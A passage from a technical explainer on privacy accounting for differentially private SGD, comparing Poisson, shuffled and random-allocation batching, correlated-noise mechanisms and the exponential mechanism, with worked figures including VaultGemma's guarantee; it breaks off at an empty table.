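In these cases they advise publishing the tightest guarantee, such as a table of the trade-off curve or the privacy profile, alongside the usual ε at a stated δ. A table is also better for comparing two mechanisms whose curves cross, because a fitted μ ranks every pair, even when neither mechanism is more private at every false positive rate. For the clinic's count, a μ fitted down to a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵ is 1 with everyone counted and about 1.35 with half the patients sampled, which ranks the sampled count as less private. Yet the sampled count is more private by the Δ-divergence, and it protects better against anyone who accepts more than 5.3 percent false positives.

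## Matching the analysis to the way batches are drawn

Every DP-SGD curve so far describes a run in which each record enters each batch independently with probability q. Most training code forms its batches differently, as Abadi and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced the algorithm. When the noise is light, ignoring this can mean reporting ε = 2 when the true value is about 11, though for years people assumed the difference was too small to matter.

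### Four ways to form a batch

In the running example of 60,000 records and batches of about 600, one pass through the data, called an epoch, takes M = 100 steps.

- Poisson sampling is the independent drawing assumed so far. In one epoch a record misses every batch 37 percent of the time, enters exactly one batch 37 percent of the time, and enters two or more otherwise. Batch sizes vary by about 24 either way.
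- Fixed-size sampling draws exactly 600 different records at random for each step, and starts afresh at the next step.
- Shuffling puts the whole dataset in random order and cuts it into 100 batches of 600, so each record enters exactly one batch per epoch.
- Random allocation, or "balls and bins", lets each record pick one of the 100 batches at random, independently of the others. Each record again enters one batch per epoch, but the batch sizes vary.

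Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) explain in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that shuffling is the default for engineering reasons. Fetching random records is slow when the dataset doesn't fit in memory. Batches of varying size are also awkward, because some software recompiles the whole program when the input shape changes, and Google's TPU chips require fixed shapes.

Fixed-size batches also complicate the definition of neighbouring datasets, because 60,001 records cannot be shuffled into 100 equal batches. Chua and colleagues therefore keep the number of records the same and compare a dataset that contains the target with one where a "ghost" record, whose gradient is always zero, replaces it. For Poisson sampling, this "zero-out" definition gives the same curves as adding or removing a record, so *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) also uses it to compare shuffling and Poisson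 sampling on equal terms.

### What the attacker has to tell apart

At each step, the attacker divides the noisy sum by the standard deviation of the noise, keeps only the component along the target's gradient, and subtracts what the other records are expected to contribute. The result is a single number, called a reading. The table lists the hardest case for the defender under each scheme.

| Scheme | Target absent | Target present | Is this the worst case? |
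|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, each step | Reading from N(0, 1) | Shifted by 1/σ with probability q | Yes |
| Fixed-size, each step | Reading from N(0, 1) | Shifted by 2/σ with probability q | Yes |
| Random allocation, each epoch | M readings from N(0, 1) | The same, with one reading at random shifted by 1/σ | Yes |
| Shuffling, each epoch | M readings, one at random shifted by 1/σ | M readings, one at random shifted by 2/σ | Nobody knows |

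The Poisson row describes the sampled Gaussian step from earlier. Under random allocation, the attacker knows that a used record shifted exactly one of the M readings but not which one. According to van Dijk and Ertan's *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, Feldman and Shenfeld (2025) proved that this is the worst case over all datasets, even when each gradient depends on the earlier ones. Feldman and Shenfeld have since published an efficient accountant for random allocation.

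The fixed-size row has a double shift because, as described earlier, the target replaces another record in the batch. The shift is largest when every other record's gradient has the maximum length and points in the opposite direction to the target's. Lebeda and colleagues found realistic DP-SGD settings where ε is about 1 with Poisson sampling and more than 10 with fixed-size sampling.

Doubling the shift roughly doubles the privacy loss when the noise is heavy, but raises it much more when the noise is light. The loss over a long run depends on the chi-squared divergence between shifted and unshifted noise, which is e^{1/σ²} − 1 and becomes e^{4/σ²} − 1 when the shift doubles. At σ = 4 the divergence rises from 0.064 to 0.28, which roughly doubles μ. At σ = 1 it rises from 1.7 to 54, which multiplies μ by about 5.6.

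### A worst case for one step may not be one for the run

Lebeda and colleagues also warn about a shortcut in some popular accountants, which find the pair of datasets that leaks most in a single step and compose that pair with itself thousands of times. This is sound for the Gaussian and Laplace mechanisms with Poisson sampling if the program treats adding and removing a record as separate cases, because each case has its own pair that stays the worst throughout the run.

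A program can underestimate δ if it merges the two cases after analyzing a single step. With sampled Laplace noise, one case has the larger δ at every ε ≥ 0 for one step, so merging discards the other, but the discarded case can have the larger δ at some ε after several steps. This happens because losses add up over steps, and a step's negative losses change the total even though they don't affect that step's own δ at ε ≥ 0. The program therefore has to keep the two cases separate until the end, as the accountants described earlier do.

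If neighbouring datasets differ by a replaced record, even this may not be enough. Lebeda and colleagues show that sampled Laplace noise can then have several worst-case datasets. The numerical accountant they built for Gaussian noise under this definition did not generally improve on the older Rényi method, which suggests that the theory for fixed-size batches under replacement is not yet tight.

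### Shuffled training with Poisson guarantees

Under Poisson sampling, the other records give no information about where the target is. Under shuffling, they can help identify which batch to inspect. Suppose that every other record contributes −1 and the target contributes +1. A batch of 600 without the target sums to −600, while the batch with the target sums to −598, or to −599 if a ghost has taken the target's place.

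If clipping allowed the other examples to contribute −1,000 each, the batch containing the target would be obvious, and shuffling would protect the target no better than a fixed order. Clipping limits their contributions to −1, which makes the effect weaker but far from negligible. Chua and colleagues conjecture that this is the worst dataset for shuffling, but they do not prove it, so the figures below are lower bounds on what shuffled training leaks.

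The comparison covers one epoch of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶. With σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 for Poisson sampling and above 10.994 for shuffling. Processing the data in a fixed order, with no randomness in the batches, gives 10.997, so shuffling lowers ε by at most about 0.003. With σ = 1.3, both values of ε are much smaller but still far apart, below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

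At σ = 0.4, Poisson sampling satisfies ε = 4 with δ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which many people would accept. For shuffling, δ at the same ε is at least 0.226. This bound comes from an attack that uses only the largest batch sum. Suppose the attacker guesses that the record was used when that sum exceeds what a batch of other records gives, such as −600, by more than 2.18 clipping bounds. By the formula of Chua and colleagues, this catches 33 percent of used records at a false positive rate of 0.18 percent. At that false positive rate, the Poisson guarantee would cap the true positive rate at 10 percent.

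Shuffling is more private than Poisson sampling against some attackers, because a record can enter several batches in one epoch under Poisson sampling but only one under shuffling. Chua and colleagues prove that at a large enough ε even a fixed order has a smaller δ than Poisson sampling, and shuffling is never less private than a fixed order. The curves of δ against ε for shuffling and Poisson sampling therefore cross, but in the example with σ = 0.4 they cross at an ε too large to be useful in practice, since shuffling still has the larger δ at ε = 12.

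The size of the gap depends mainly on the noise. Van Dijk and Ertan derive the chi-squared divergence of the shuffled pair when M is large and compare it with that of the random-allocation pair. At σ = 1, their formulas make it 25 times as large, which is equivalent to a μ five times as large. At σ = 4, it is only 1.27 times as large, and μ is about 13 percent larger. For someone who shuffles, the error in the reported guarantee is therefore small with heavy noise, but at σ = 0.5 the guarantee means very little.

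This objection applies to many published results. Chua and colleagues quote a 2023 survey in which Ponomareva and colleagues call reporting Poisson bounds for other samplers "common, though inaccurate". PyTorch's Opacus library was a rare exception because it offered real Poisson sampling. TensorFlow Privacy's accounting function displays a note that it assumes Poisson batches, but the data loader may still draw them another way.

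In a follow-up, *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) extended the lower bounds to several epochs, both for shuffling once and reusing the order and for reshuffling every epoch. When they trained models at the same σ, shuffling and Poisson sampling gave similar accuracy, so shuffling had no accuracy advantage to offset its weaker privacy guarantee. When they chose σ to meet the same small ε, shuffling gave worse models, even though their privacy accounting was optimistic for shuffling.

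### One epoch and the size of e^{1/σ²}

Two results from 2026 give formulas for how much noise is needed to hide a record that enters one of M batches. Both concern the random-allocation pair, in which one distribution is M readings of pure noise and the other is the same except that one reading, chosen at random, is shifted by 1/σ. This pair also arises under shuffling if every other record contributes nothing, so an attack on it also works against shuffling.

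Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, use the test on the largest reading. With threshold t, the error rates are

$$\alpha=1-\Phi(t)^M,\qquad \beta=\Phi(t-1/\sigma)\,\Phi(t)^{M-1}.$$

They set t = 1/σ. The shifted reading then exceeds the threshold half the time. If 1/σ is at least √(2 ln M), which is about as high as the largest of M noise readings usually gets, false alarms are rare. It follows that one epoch of shuffled training must satisfy at least one of

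$$\sigma\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \eta\ge\frac12\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi\ln M}}\right),$$

where η is the attacker's advantage. (They state the second condition as a distance between the curve and the line of random guessing, which is η divided by √2.)

For M = 10,000 the noise threshold is σ = 0.233, and the attacker's advantage is at least 0.45 at or below it. At the threshold, an attacker can achieve this by guessing that the record was used whenever any of the 10,000 readings exceeds 4.29. This happens in 8.5 percent of runs without the record and 54 percent of runs with it. An advantage of 0.45 matches Gaussian noise with μ = 1.2, slightly beyond the level that Dong and colleagues call borderline.

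The threshold falls very slowly as M grows, from 0.24 at M = 5,000 to 0.17 at M = 23 million. The same result holds for Poisson sampling with the advantage multiplied by 0.63, because a record enters at least one batch in an epoch 63 percent of the time.

Van Dijk and Ertan's paper on random allocation approaches from the other side, with a guarantee for enough noise. The best test uses the likelihood ratio

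$$L=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{x_j/\sigma-1/(2\sigma^2)},$$

where x_j is the j-th reading. If the target is absent, L is an average of M independent terms with mean 1 and variance e^{1/σ²} − 1, so its standard deviation is close to

$$\mu=\sqrt{\frac{e^{1/\sigma^2}-1}{M-1}}.$$

When e^{1/σ²} is much smaller than M, L is nearly always close to 1, and the attacker learns almost nothing. Van Dijk and Ertan make this precise with the Berry–Esseen theorem, which bounds how far the distribution of an average can be from normal. They prove a bound of the form f(α) ≥ 1 − α − δ, where δ is μ times a factor that depends only on σ, plus small corrections.

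At σ = 1 the multiple is about 8, and bringing the curve within 0.01 of random guessing takes M ≈ 1.14 million steps in the epoch. Sharpening one constant reduces this to 430,000 steps. At M = 10,000, the simpler formula allows an advantage of 11 percent.

These requirements come more from the proof than from the mechanism. The attacker's advantage is half the average of |L − 1|, which for a nearly normal L is μ/√(2π), or about 0.4μ. Van Dijk and Ertan's numerical check agrees with this to within 0.02 percent at the settings they computed. By that estimate, about 2,700 steps are enough for an advantage of 0.01 at σ = 1, and 10,000 steps give 0.005. Using the Berry–Esseen theorem makes the bound on δ 20 times larger, and hence the required M 400 times larger. Anyone can check the resulting guarantee with a calculator, but the numerical accountant is better for choosing training parameters.

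Comparing e^{1/σ²} with M explains both results. Most of the average of e^{x/σ − 1/(2σ²)} comes from readings near x = 1/σ. If M noise readings usually include many of that size, they can hide the target's reading. If they almost never include one that large, the target's reading stands out and the attacker spots it. At Ertan and van Dijk's threshold, e^{1/σ²} equals M². The conditions of the random-allocation theorem imply σ ≥ √(3/ln M), where e^{1/σ²} is at most the cube root of M. For M = 10,000, neither result covers the range from σ = 0.23 to σ = 0.57, which is left to numerical methods.

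Over many epochs, the random-allocation theorem gets much looser because its error adds up linearly. At σ = 1, keeping the total error reasonable over 100 epochs would take about 11 billion steps per epoch. A second theorem in the same paper has a better rate but no explicit error term. With fixed σ and fresh allocation in each of E epochs, the curve approaches a Gaussian one with

$$\mu=\sqrt{\frac{E\,(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)}{M}}.$$

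This is the same limit formula as for Poisson sampling, with q = 1/M and T = EM. In long runs with many steps per epoch, random allocation is therefore as private as Poisson sampling, and it keeps the convenience of using each record once per epoch.

### Is the limit fundamental?

Ertan and van Dijk argue that their threshold shows a basic conflict between privacy and accuracy. They trained models with σ exactly at the threshold and found large losses in accuracy. A ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10, with batches of 128, reached 82.2 percent accuracy after 25 epochs without noise or clipping, and 43.4 percent with σ = 0.29. A text classifier with 136 million parameters fell from 91.4 to 82.6 percent. The noise also provided little privacy, since the shuffling accountant of Chua and colleagues gives ε of at least 19.5 after one epoch of the CIFAR-10 run and at least 219 after 25.

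The theorem is sound, but it rules out very little of what people do in practice. The private runs discussed so far had σ between 0.5 and 21, all above the threshold for their batch sizes. Practitioners reach these noise levels by using larger batches. DP-SGD divides the noisy sum by the batch size L, so the noise that disturbs training is σ/L. In the run above, σ/L is 0.29/128, or 0.0023 clipping bounds per coordinate. The CIFAR-10 run described earlier with σ = 9.4 used batches of about 16,500, so its σ/L was four times smaller. It reached 81.4 percent accuracy under a nominal ε of 8, but it also used a different network and about 660 epochs, so the comparison isn't clean.

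Ertan and van Dijk's own table points the same way. Going from batches of 128 to batches of 512 raised the required σ from 0.29 to 0.33, yet accuracy with noise after 25 epochs rose from 43.4 to 61.9 percent. They also tuned the optimiser without noise and kept those settings for the noisy runs, adjusting only the clipping bound, so their losses are probably larger than necessary. (They say that peak accuracy was not the aim.)

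Computation is therefore the binding constraint. A trainer with a large enough dataset and budget can escape the threshold by using much larger batches for many more steps. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the attacker, who sees every noisy update, and not to DP-SGD as an algorithm. That is fair, but every other guarantee in this comparison assumes the same attacker, who has an advantage of half a percent per epoch at σ = 1 and M = 10,000.

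### Keeping the batches secret

Sampling protects the target only if the attacker doesn't know which batches included it. If the attacker does know, only the noise protects the target, and a record that enters k batches has the trade-off curve of Gaussian noise with μ = √k/σ, whatever the sampling rate. In the running example, with q = 0.01, σ = 1 and 10,000 steps, knowing the batches raises μ from 1.31 to 10, and the attacker is almost never wrong.

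If the dataset is not shuffled, anyone who knows the file order can work out which batch each record is in. A partial shuffle reveals some of this information. Chua and colleagues mention TensorFlow's shuffle function, which keeps a buffer of records, returns a random one and replaces it with the next record in the file. If the buffer is smaller than the dataset, a record near the end of the file cannot appear in an early batch, so the attacker can rule those batches out.

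The server that counts messages in distributed training is another leak. Feldman and colleagues explain that adding noise to the counts before publishing them does not by itself solve this, because the counts and the gradient sums depend on the same random draws, and two releases that are each private can together reveal everything. Their footnote gives the example of publishing a value plus noise and then publishing the noise.

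Their solution is to add a random number of dummy records, which contribute zero, to every batch. An observer who counts one extra message cannot tell whether it came from the target or from a dummy. In the analysis, the attacker also sees the number of dummies at each step, plus one if the target is in the batch. This count is part of the step that the accountant samples, so sampling protects it too. In their experiments with a suitable distribution of dummies, this weakened the privacy guarantee by less than 1 percent once the average number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the batch size. For batches of 600, that is about 24 dummies, or 4 percent more messages.

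Dummies also help when the batch size is capped. Suppose code draws Poisson batches but truncates any that exceed the memory limit. In a full batch, the target displaces another record, which brings back the double shift of fixed-size sampling. The simplest fix is to add the probability of an overflow to δ, but this forces the average batch well below the cap. Ganesh's *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (2025) counts the double shift only as often as a batch can overflow. With dummies, a dummy rather than another person's record takes the place of a missing target, so the shift stays single. Feldman and colleagues found that, at the same share of real records per batch, their method leaked less than the bound from Ganesh's analysis.

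### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, was trained with a sampler that matches its privacy accounting. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the team trained it from scratch with DP-SGD on truncated Poisson batches, the scheme that Chua and colleagues introduced in *Scalable DP-SGD*. The data loader draws each batch at random during training, pads small batches with empty examples and trims oversized ones. The team computed the privacy guarantee with Chua and colleagues' analysis of this sampler, under the zero-out definition.

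The run took 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences and σ = 0.614. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments).

Truncation should have almost no effect on the privacy guarantee here. The hardware processed 524,288 sequences per step (2,048 chips × 4 examples × 64 rounds), which is presumably the cap on batch size. Batch sizes have a standard deviation of about 720, so the cap is nearly nine standard deviations above the average. The chance that any of the 100,000 batches exceeded the cap is about one in ten trillion, far below δ. The padding is about 1 percent, consistent with the report's figure of less than 2 percent.

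If the packed dataset kept all 13 trillion tokens, it had about 12.7 billion sequences. One epoch is then M ≈ 24,500 steps, and an average sequence entered about four batches. Ertan and van Dijk's threshold for this M is 0.22, and VaultGemma's σ is nearly three times that. In the earlier comparison, e^{1/σ²} is 14, far smaller than M.

The attacker's advantage over the whole run is at most half the square root of the chi-squared divergence, or about 2.3 percent. The bound implied by the published ε = 2 is 76 percent.

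Either of two changes would have weakened this guarantee. If an attacker learned which four batches contained a given sequence, the noise alone would give μ = 3.3, which is about ε = 25 at the same δ, and an advantage of 90 percent. If the team had shuffled the data with the same σ, the test on the largest reading would have had an advantage of about 12 percent after a single epoch on the worst-case dataset, compared with at most 1.2 percent under Poisson sampling. In that dataset, every other sequence's gradient has the maximum allowed norm and points opposite to the target's. A web crawl would not produce such a dataset, but the guarantee has to cover it.

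Repeated text weakens the guarantee, as does a person appearing in several documents. The training mixture could include one document up to seven times, and the team counts repeated sequences as separate records. The published ε and δ therefore apply to each copy separately, but seven copies of a sequence would enter about 29 batches in total.

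## Comparing subsampled training with noise-only training

The privacy guarantee of subsampled training holds only if the batches stay secret and the code draws them by the method used in the privacy accounting. Noise-only training requires neither condition. We set both to the same trade-off curve, that is, the same μ, and compare how much noise reaches the model and how much computation each method takes.

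### Training on the full batch

A run of T steps on all N records with noise multiplier σ₁ has exactly the Gaussian curve with μ = √T/σ₁. For a subsampled run, the limit formula gives μ ≈ q√(T(e^{1/σ²} − 1)). The two are equal when

$$\sigma_1=\frac{1}{q\sqrt{e^{1/\sigma^2}-1}} .$$

The subsampled run divides its noisy sum by qN, so each coordinate of its average gradient carries noise of standard deviation σC/(qN). For the full-batch run the figure is σ₁C/N. The ratio of the first to the second is

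$$\frac{\sigma}{q\,\sigma_1}=\sigma\sqrt{e^{1/\sigma^2}-1},$$

which depends on neither q nor T. Subsampled training has about 3.7 times as much noise on the average gradient at σ = 0.5, 1.31 times at σ = 1 and 1.07 times at σ = 2. A record that enters one step in a hundred at full strength gives an attacker more evidence than one that enters every step at a hundredth of the strength, because the likelihood ratio grows exponentially with the size of the shift. Under heavy noise the exponential is nearly a straight line and the difference disappears.

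Full-batch training computes 1/q times as many gradients per step as subsampled training. In the running example (60,000 records, q = 0.01, σ = 1, 10,000 steps), using the full batch reduces the noise by 24 percent but raises the number of gradients from 6 million to 600 million. If computation is fixed at 6 million gradients, full-batch training can run for only 100 steps.

Most of the gain from increasing the batch size comes well before the full batch. At σ = 0.5, the noise in the averaged gradient is 3.7 times that of full-batch training. At the same T and μ, a batch four times as large allows σ = 0.82 and reduces this ratio to 1.5. A batch ten times as large reduces it to 1.12.

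Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, use the same quantity to explain why practitioners keep finding that large batches help private training, although small ones often generalise better without privacy. They split the variance of the estimated gradient into a part from the random batch and a part from the privacy noise. With independent draws, and gradients in units of the clipping bound, the variance of coordinate j is

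$$\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_i g_{ij}^2+\Big(\frac{\sigma}{q}\Big)^2 .$$

The first term falls as q grows and vanishes at q = 1. For the second, they prove that at a fixed budget and q, σ/q approaches the full-batch noise multiplier as the number of steps goes to infinity.

That result appears to conflict with the factor of 1.31, which more steps do not reduce, because the two take different limits. With q fixed, σ must grow at least like √T as the number of steps T increases, and σ√(e^{1/σ²} − 1) tends to 1 as σ grows. The limit formula instead holds σ fixed and lets q shrink like 1/√T, so this expression stays above 1. In their numerical results for finite runs, σ/q was always above the full-batch value, and furthest above it at the smallest q. They conclude that subsampling saves computation but does not improve accuracy at a given privacy level.

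For a single step, they found that σ/q falls as q rises, provided that ε and q are both at least 4δ. (Their proof relied on a condition that they could only check numerically, but Kalinin has since proved it.) The restriction on ε and q matters because the curves of the sampled step and the full-batch step cross. In the earlier one-step example with q = 0.1 and σ = 1, σ/q is 10. A full-batch step with the same advantage needs σ = 10.4, so the sampled step is slightly less noisy. But a full-batch step matched at ε = 1.7 and δ = 10⁻⁵ needs only σ = 2.3, so the sampled step is more than four times as noisy.

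The choice of matching point makes a large difference for VaultGemma, whose training sequences each entered about four batches. A full-batch run with the same 100,000 steps and the same budget, ε = 2 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, would have μ = 0.33 and about a sixteenth of the noise on the average gradient. But it would allow an attacker an advantage of 13 percent, against at most 2.3 percent for the actual run. If the full-batch run had to match the limit formula's μ of about 0.05, the noise reduction would be 2.2-fold instead of sixteenfold. The rest of the sixteenfold reduction would come from weaker privacy at moderate false positive rates. Full-batch training would be impractical for VaultGemma in any case, since it would need about 24,500 times as many gradients.

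### Noise that later steps cancel

Training can use small batches without choosing them at random. With a fixed learning rate, the weights after t steps equal the starting weights minus the learning rate times the sum of all the noisy gradients so far. If each step adds independent noise, the noise in that sum grows like √t. Correlated noise mechanisms slow this growth by subtracting part of the earlier noise at each step.

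Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, work through a simple version with one parameter λ between 0 and 1. Let z₁, z₂, … be independent Gaussian vectors. Step t releases

$$\hat g_t=g_t+z_t-\lambda z_{t-1},$$

where g_t is the sum of clipped gradients. In the total after t steps, most of each old noise vector has gone, and what remains is z_t + (1 − λ)(z₁ + … + z_{t−1}).

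The attacker knows λ and can undo the cancellation by computing y_t = ĝ_t + λy_{t−1} step by step. The result is

$$y_t=\big(g_t+\lambda g_{t-1}+\lambda^2 g_{t-2}+\dots\big)+z_t .$$

Anyone can convert the y's back into the ĝ's, so the two sequences contain the same information. Each y has fresh noise, but a record that entered at step s shifts y_s by up to one clipping bound, y_{s+1} by up to λ clipping bounds, y_{s+2} by up to λ², and so on. The total shift has Euclidean length at most 1/√(1 − λ²) clipping bounds.

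The entire run is therefore one Gaussian release of a very long vector. If z has a standard deviation of σ times the length of the longest possible shift, the run has the trade-off curve G_{1/σ}. Deriving this curve requires no composition over steps and no limit theorem. Each gradient depends on earlier noisy outputs, but Pillutla and colleagues show that for Gaussian noise this does not weaken the guarantee.

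In a single pass of 10,000 steps at σ = 1, with each record used once, setting λ = 0.99 gives each step noise of about 10 clipping bounds, compared with 1 for independent noise with the same trade-off curve. After 10,000 steps, the noise in the summed gradients is 10 clipping bounds, compared with 100 for independent noise, so the weights follow a less noisy path even though each gradient is noisier.

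Other patterns of cancellation reduce the error further. In general, training adds the rows of K⁻¹Z, where Z holds independent noise and K is a lower-triangular matrix. Papers call this matrix C, but here C is the clipping bound. When each record enters once, the longest column of K determines the privacy loss. The method is also called matrix factorisation because the matrix that turns gradients into running sums is the product of K and a second matrix, which determines the error. With the best λ, the worst-case squared error grows like √T, and the best matrices reduce this to a power of log T.

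The first such training algorithm was DP-FTRL, from *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021). It builds each running sum from a binary tree of noisy partial sums, and its noise matches that of subsampled DP-SGD up to a factor polynomial in log T. According to *Near Exact Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2024), a 2022 method that allowed several passes through the data was the first to beat DP-SGD substantially at practical values of ε.

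### Where each method has less noise

When a record is used several times, its shifts overlap, and the sensitivity depends on how many times it is used and how far apart those uses are. Suppose the running example processes its 100 batches in the same fixed order in each of 100 epochs, and the attacker knows the order. Then λ = 0.98 is a good choice, and the sensitivity of the whole run is 57 times the clipping bound under the zero-out definition of neighbours.

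The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in the sum of all 10,000 noisy gradients, in units of the clipping bound. The full-batch sum is rescaled by q to make it comparable, and the DP-SGD column uses the limit formula.

| μ of the run | Full batch | DP-SGD, q = 0.01 | Correlated noise, fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 212 | 256 |
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 128 |
| 1.31 | 76 | 100 | 98 |
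| 2 | 50 | 79 | 64 |
| 3 | 33 | 66 | 43 |

A record that enters 100 times can shift the total by 100 clipping bounds. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation below 100/μ clipping bounds would therefore break the guarantee even if the trainer published only the total. Full-batch training needs exactly this minimum. Training with correlated noise needs 1.28 times the minimum at every μ and computes no more gradients than DP-SGD. DP-SGD needs close to the minimum when the noise is heavy and far more when it is light, so the two methods need equal noise at a μ of about 1.3.

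The noise in the final sum is only a proxy for model quality. After the first 100 steps at μ = 1, the noise in the running sum is 58 times the clipping bound with correlated noise and 12 times with DP-SGD. A matrix tuned for the whole run would narrow that gap.

Experiments show the same pattern. Pillutla and colleagues reproduce a comparison on CIFAR-10, at δ = 10⁻⁵, in which correlated noise without sampling is more accurate than subsampled DP-SGD at ε = 3 and above. *Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* (McKenna, 2024) summarises earlier results as showing that DP-SGD tends to do better at small ε with many epochs, and correlated noise at large ε with few.

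The CIFAR-10 comparison used a network of about half a million weights and batches of 500, and Pillutla and colleagues caution that much larger batches and networks reach far higher accuracy at the same privacy budgets. Correlated noise also helps least when batches are large. In the CIFAR-10 run discussed earlier with σ = 9.4, DP-SGD's noise on the average gradient was within 0.3 percent of its full-batch value.

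The advantage also has some theoretical support. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) proves that correlated noise does better than independent noise for linear regression. Pillutla and colleagues explain that analyses of this kind leave the gradients unclipped, so they isolate the effect of the correlations but don't describe a private algorithm.

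The case for correlated noise is strongest when training can't use random batches. In federated learning, phones train a shared model without handing over their data. A phone takes part only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, so the server cannot choose phones uniformly at random. The server can limit how many times each phone contributes and enforce a minimum gap between contributions, which is all the correlated-noise guarantee requires. Data that drift over time, such as hospital records during an epidemic, pose a similar problem because the model should train on them in order.

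Correlated noise takes extra memory because the trainer keeps old noise to cancel it later. If K has b non-zero diagonals, or bands, the trainer stores about b vectors, each as long as the model. For a billion weights and 256 bands, McKenna puts this at a terabyte, or 1 GB per machine across 1,024 machines. *DP-λCGD* (2026) uses a one-parameter matrix, needs no additional memory, and trains nearly as fast as DP-SGD.

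### Adding random batches to correlated noise

A trainer who can draw secret random batches would like both the sampling and the noise to protect privacy, but the combined privacy loss is hard to calculate. The usual method adds up the losses of separate steps, and steps that share noise can't be analyzed separately.

Banded matrices restore the separation. If K has b bands, a record's gradient at step t affects only y_t to y_{t+b−1}. Pillutla and colleagues describe block-cyclic Poisson sampling, which splits the data into b blocks and samples from one block at a time, in rotation, at rate bq to keep the batch size the same. Uses of the same record are then at least b steps apart, so they affect separate outputs. The run therefore has any privacy guarantee that DP-SGD would have with T/b steps, sampling rate bq and the same σ.

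Putting those values into the limit formula gives

$$\mu\approx bq\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{b}\,\big(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\big)}=\sqrt b\;\cdot\;q\sqrt{T\,\big(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\big)} ,$$

so b bands multiply DP-SGD's μ by √b. They are worthwhile only if the cancellation saves more than that. One band is DP-SGD itself, and a trainer can choose b by computing the error in advance, without touching the data. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, correlated noise with sampling was more accurate than DP-SGD at every ε.

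*Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (Dong and Ganesh, 2026) proposes a sampler that keeps more of the sampling randomness than rotation does. Rotation excludes every record outside the current block, whether or not training has used it recently. The new sampler excludes only the records used in the last b − 1 batches and draws independently from the rest. In a production run the paper describes, with 14.7 million records, batches of about 1,793 and 256 bands, rotation draws from 0.4 percent of the data at each step. The new sampler draws from about 97 percent, so its sampling rate is about 250 times lower.

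They account for the run's privacy loss by simulation. A program samples complete output sequences with the record present, computes each sequence's likelihood ratio, and estimates δ from the ratios. Because a record can enter the run in exponentially many patterns, they compute the ratio by a recursion that works back from the last step. They then add a margin for simulation error to turn the estimate into a guarantee.

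For the production run, at ε = 10 and δ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, the new sampler lowered σ from 0.627 to 0.47. Checking each candidate value of σ took 300 days of processor time, which the researchers consider small compared with the compute used for training. DP-SGD with independent draws would need a σ of at least 0.368. Although this minimum is below 0.47, it does not make DP-SGD more accurate, because none of its noise cancels.

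In their experiments on CINIC-10, an image dataset extending CIFAR-10, the new sampler was up to 2 percentage points more accurate than rotation and up to 4 points more accurate than random allocation. They also fine-tuned a small language model on abstracts of scientific papers, with a privacy guarantee for each author rather than each paper. DP-SGD had the lowest loss at ε = 1, and correlated noise with their sampler had the lowest from ε = 2 upwards. Correlated noise without sampling failed to train at ε = 2 or below.

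Two recent papers cover the remaining batch schemes. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) replaces the simulation with direct computation when each record is assigned to a batch at random. *Optimization Risk Bounds for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Trained by DP-SGD with Correlated Noise* (2026) derives a formula for the noise needed with fixed-size batches.

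With random batches, correlated noise no longer has an exactly Gaussian trade-off curve. In the production run, a record enters 0.9 batches on average over all 7,200 steps, which is too few for a single μ to describe the curve well. Comparing this run with an unsampled run at ε = 10 therefore has the same weakness as the comparisons of large and small batches.

### Releasing a random draw

The exponential mechanism is a third way to train without sampling the data. It picks a model at random, favouring those with low loss, and adds no noise to the gradients. It releases one draw of the weights x from the density proportional to exp(−kF(x)), where F(x) is the average loss on the data. A larger k makes the model more accurate but less private.

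The clinic's count is a special case. With the loss ½(x − s)², where s is the true count, the density is that of s plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/k.

Gopi, Lee and Liu (2022), in *Private Convex Optimization via Exponential Mechanism*, extend the Gaussian curve from this case to a wide class of losses. Suppose the losses are convex, meaning that the loss surface has no separate valleys, and add a penalty of (m/2)‖x‖² to F. Suppose also that replacing one of the n records changes that record's loss by a function with slope at most G. Their theorem then makes the mechanism μ-GDP with

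$$\mu=\frac{G}{n}\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}} .$$

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two datasets is the difference of the two exponents, so it changes with x at a rate of at most kG/n. The penalty concentrates the density at least as tightly as a Gaussian with variance 1/(km). The proof then uses an inequality about such densities to show that no test can distinguish the two datasets better than it could distinguish two Gaussians with that variance whose centres are a correspondingly small distance apart. The clinic's quadratic loss attains this bound, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

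With suitable k and m, the expected extra loss grows like the square root of the number of weights, the same optimal rate as noisy gradient descent. Older analyses of the exponential mechanism under pure differential privacy gave a loss proportional to the number of weights.

The theorem does not cover neural networks because their losses are not convex. Drawing from the density also takes a lot of computation. At constant ε, the method of Gopi, Lee and Liu needs about n² single-record loss evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors, or 3.6 billion for 60,000 records. The draw is approximate, and its error adds to δ.

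The table sets out what each method assumes, what it costs, and how close its trade-off curve is to a Gaussian one.

| Method | What the guarantee assumes | Computing cost | Trade-off curve |
|---|---|---|---|
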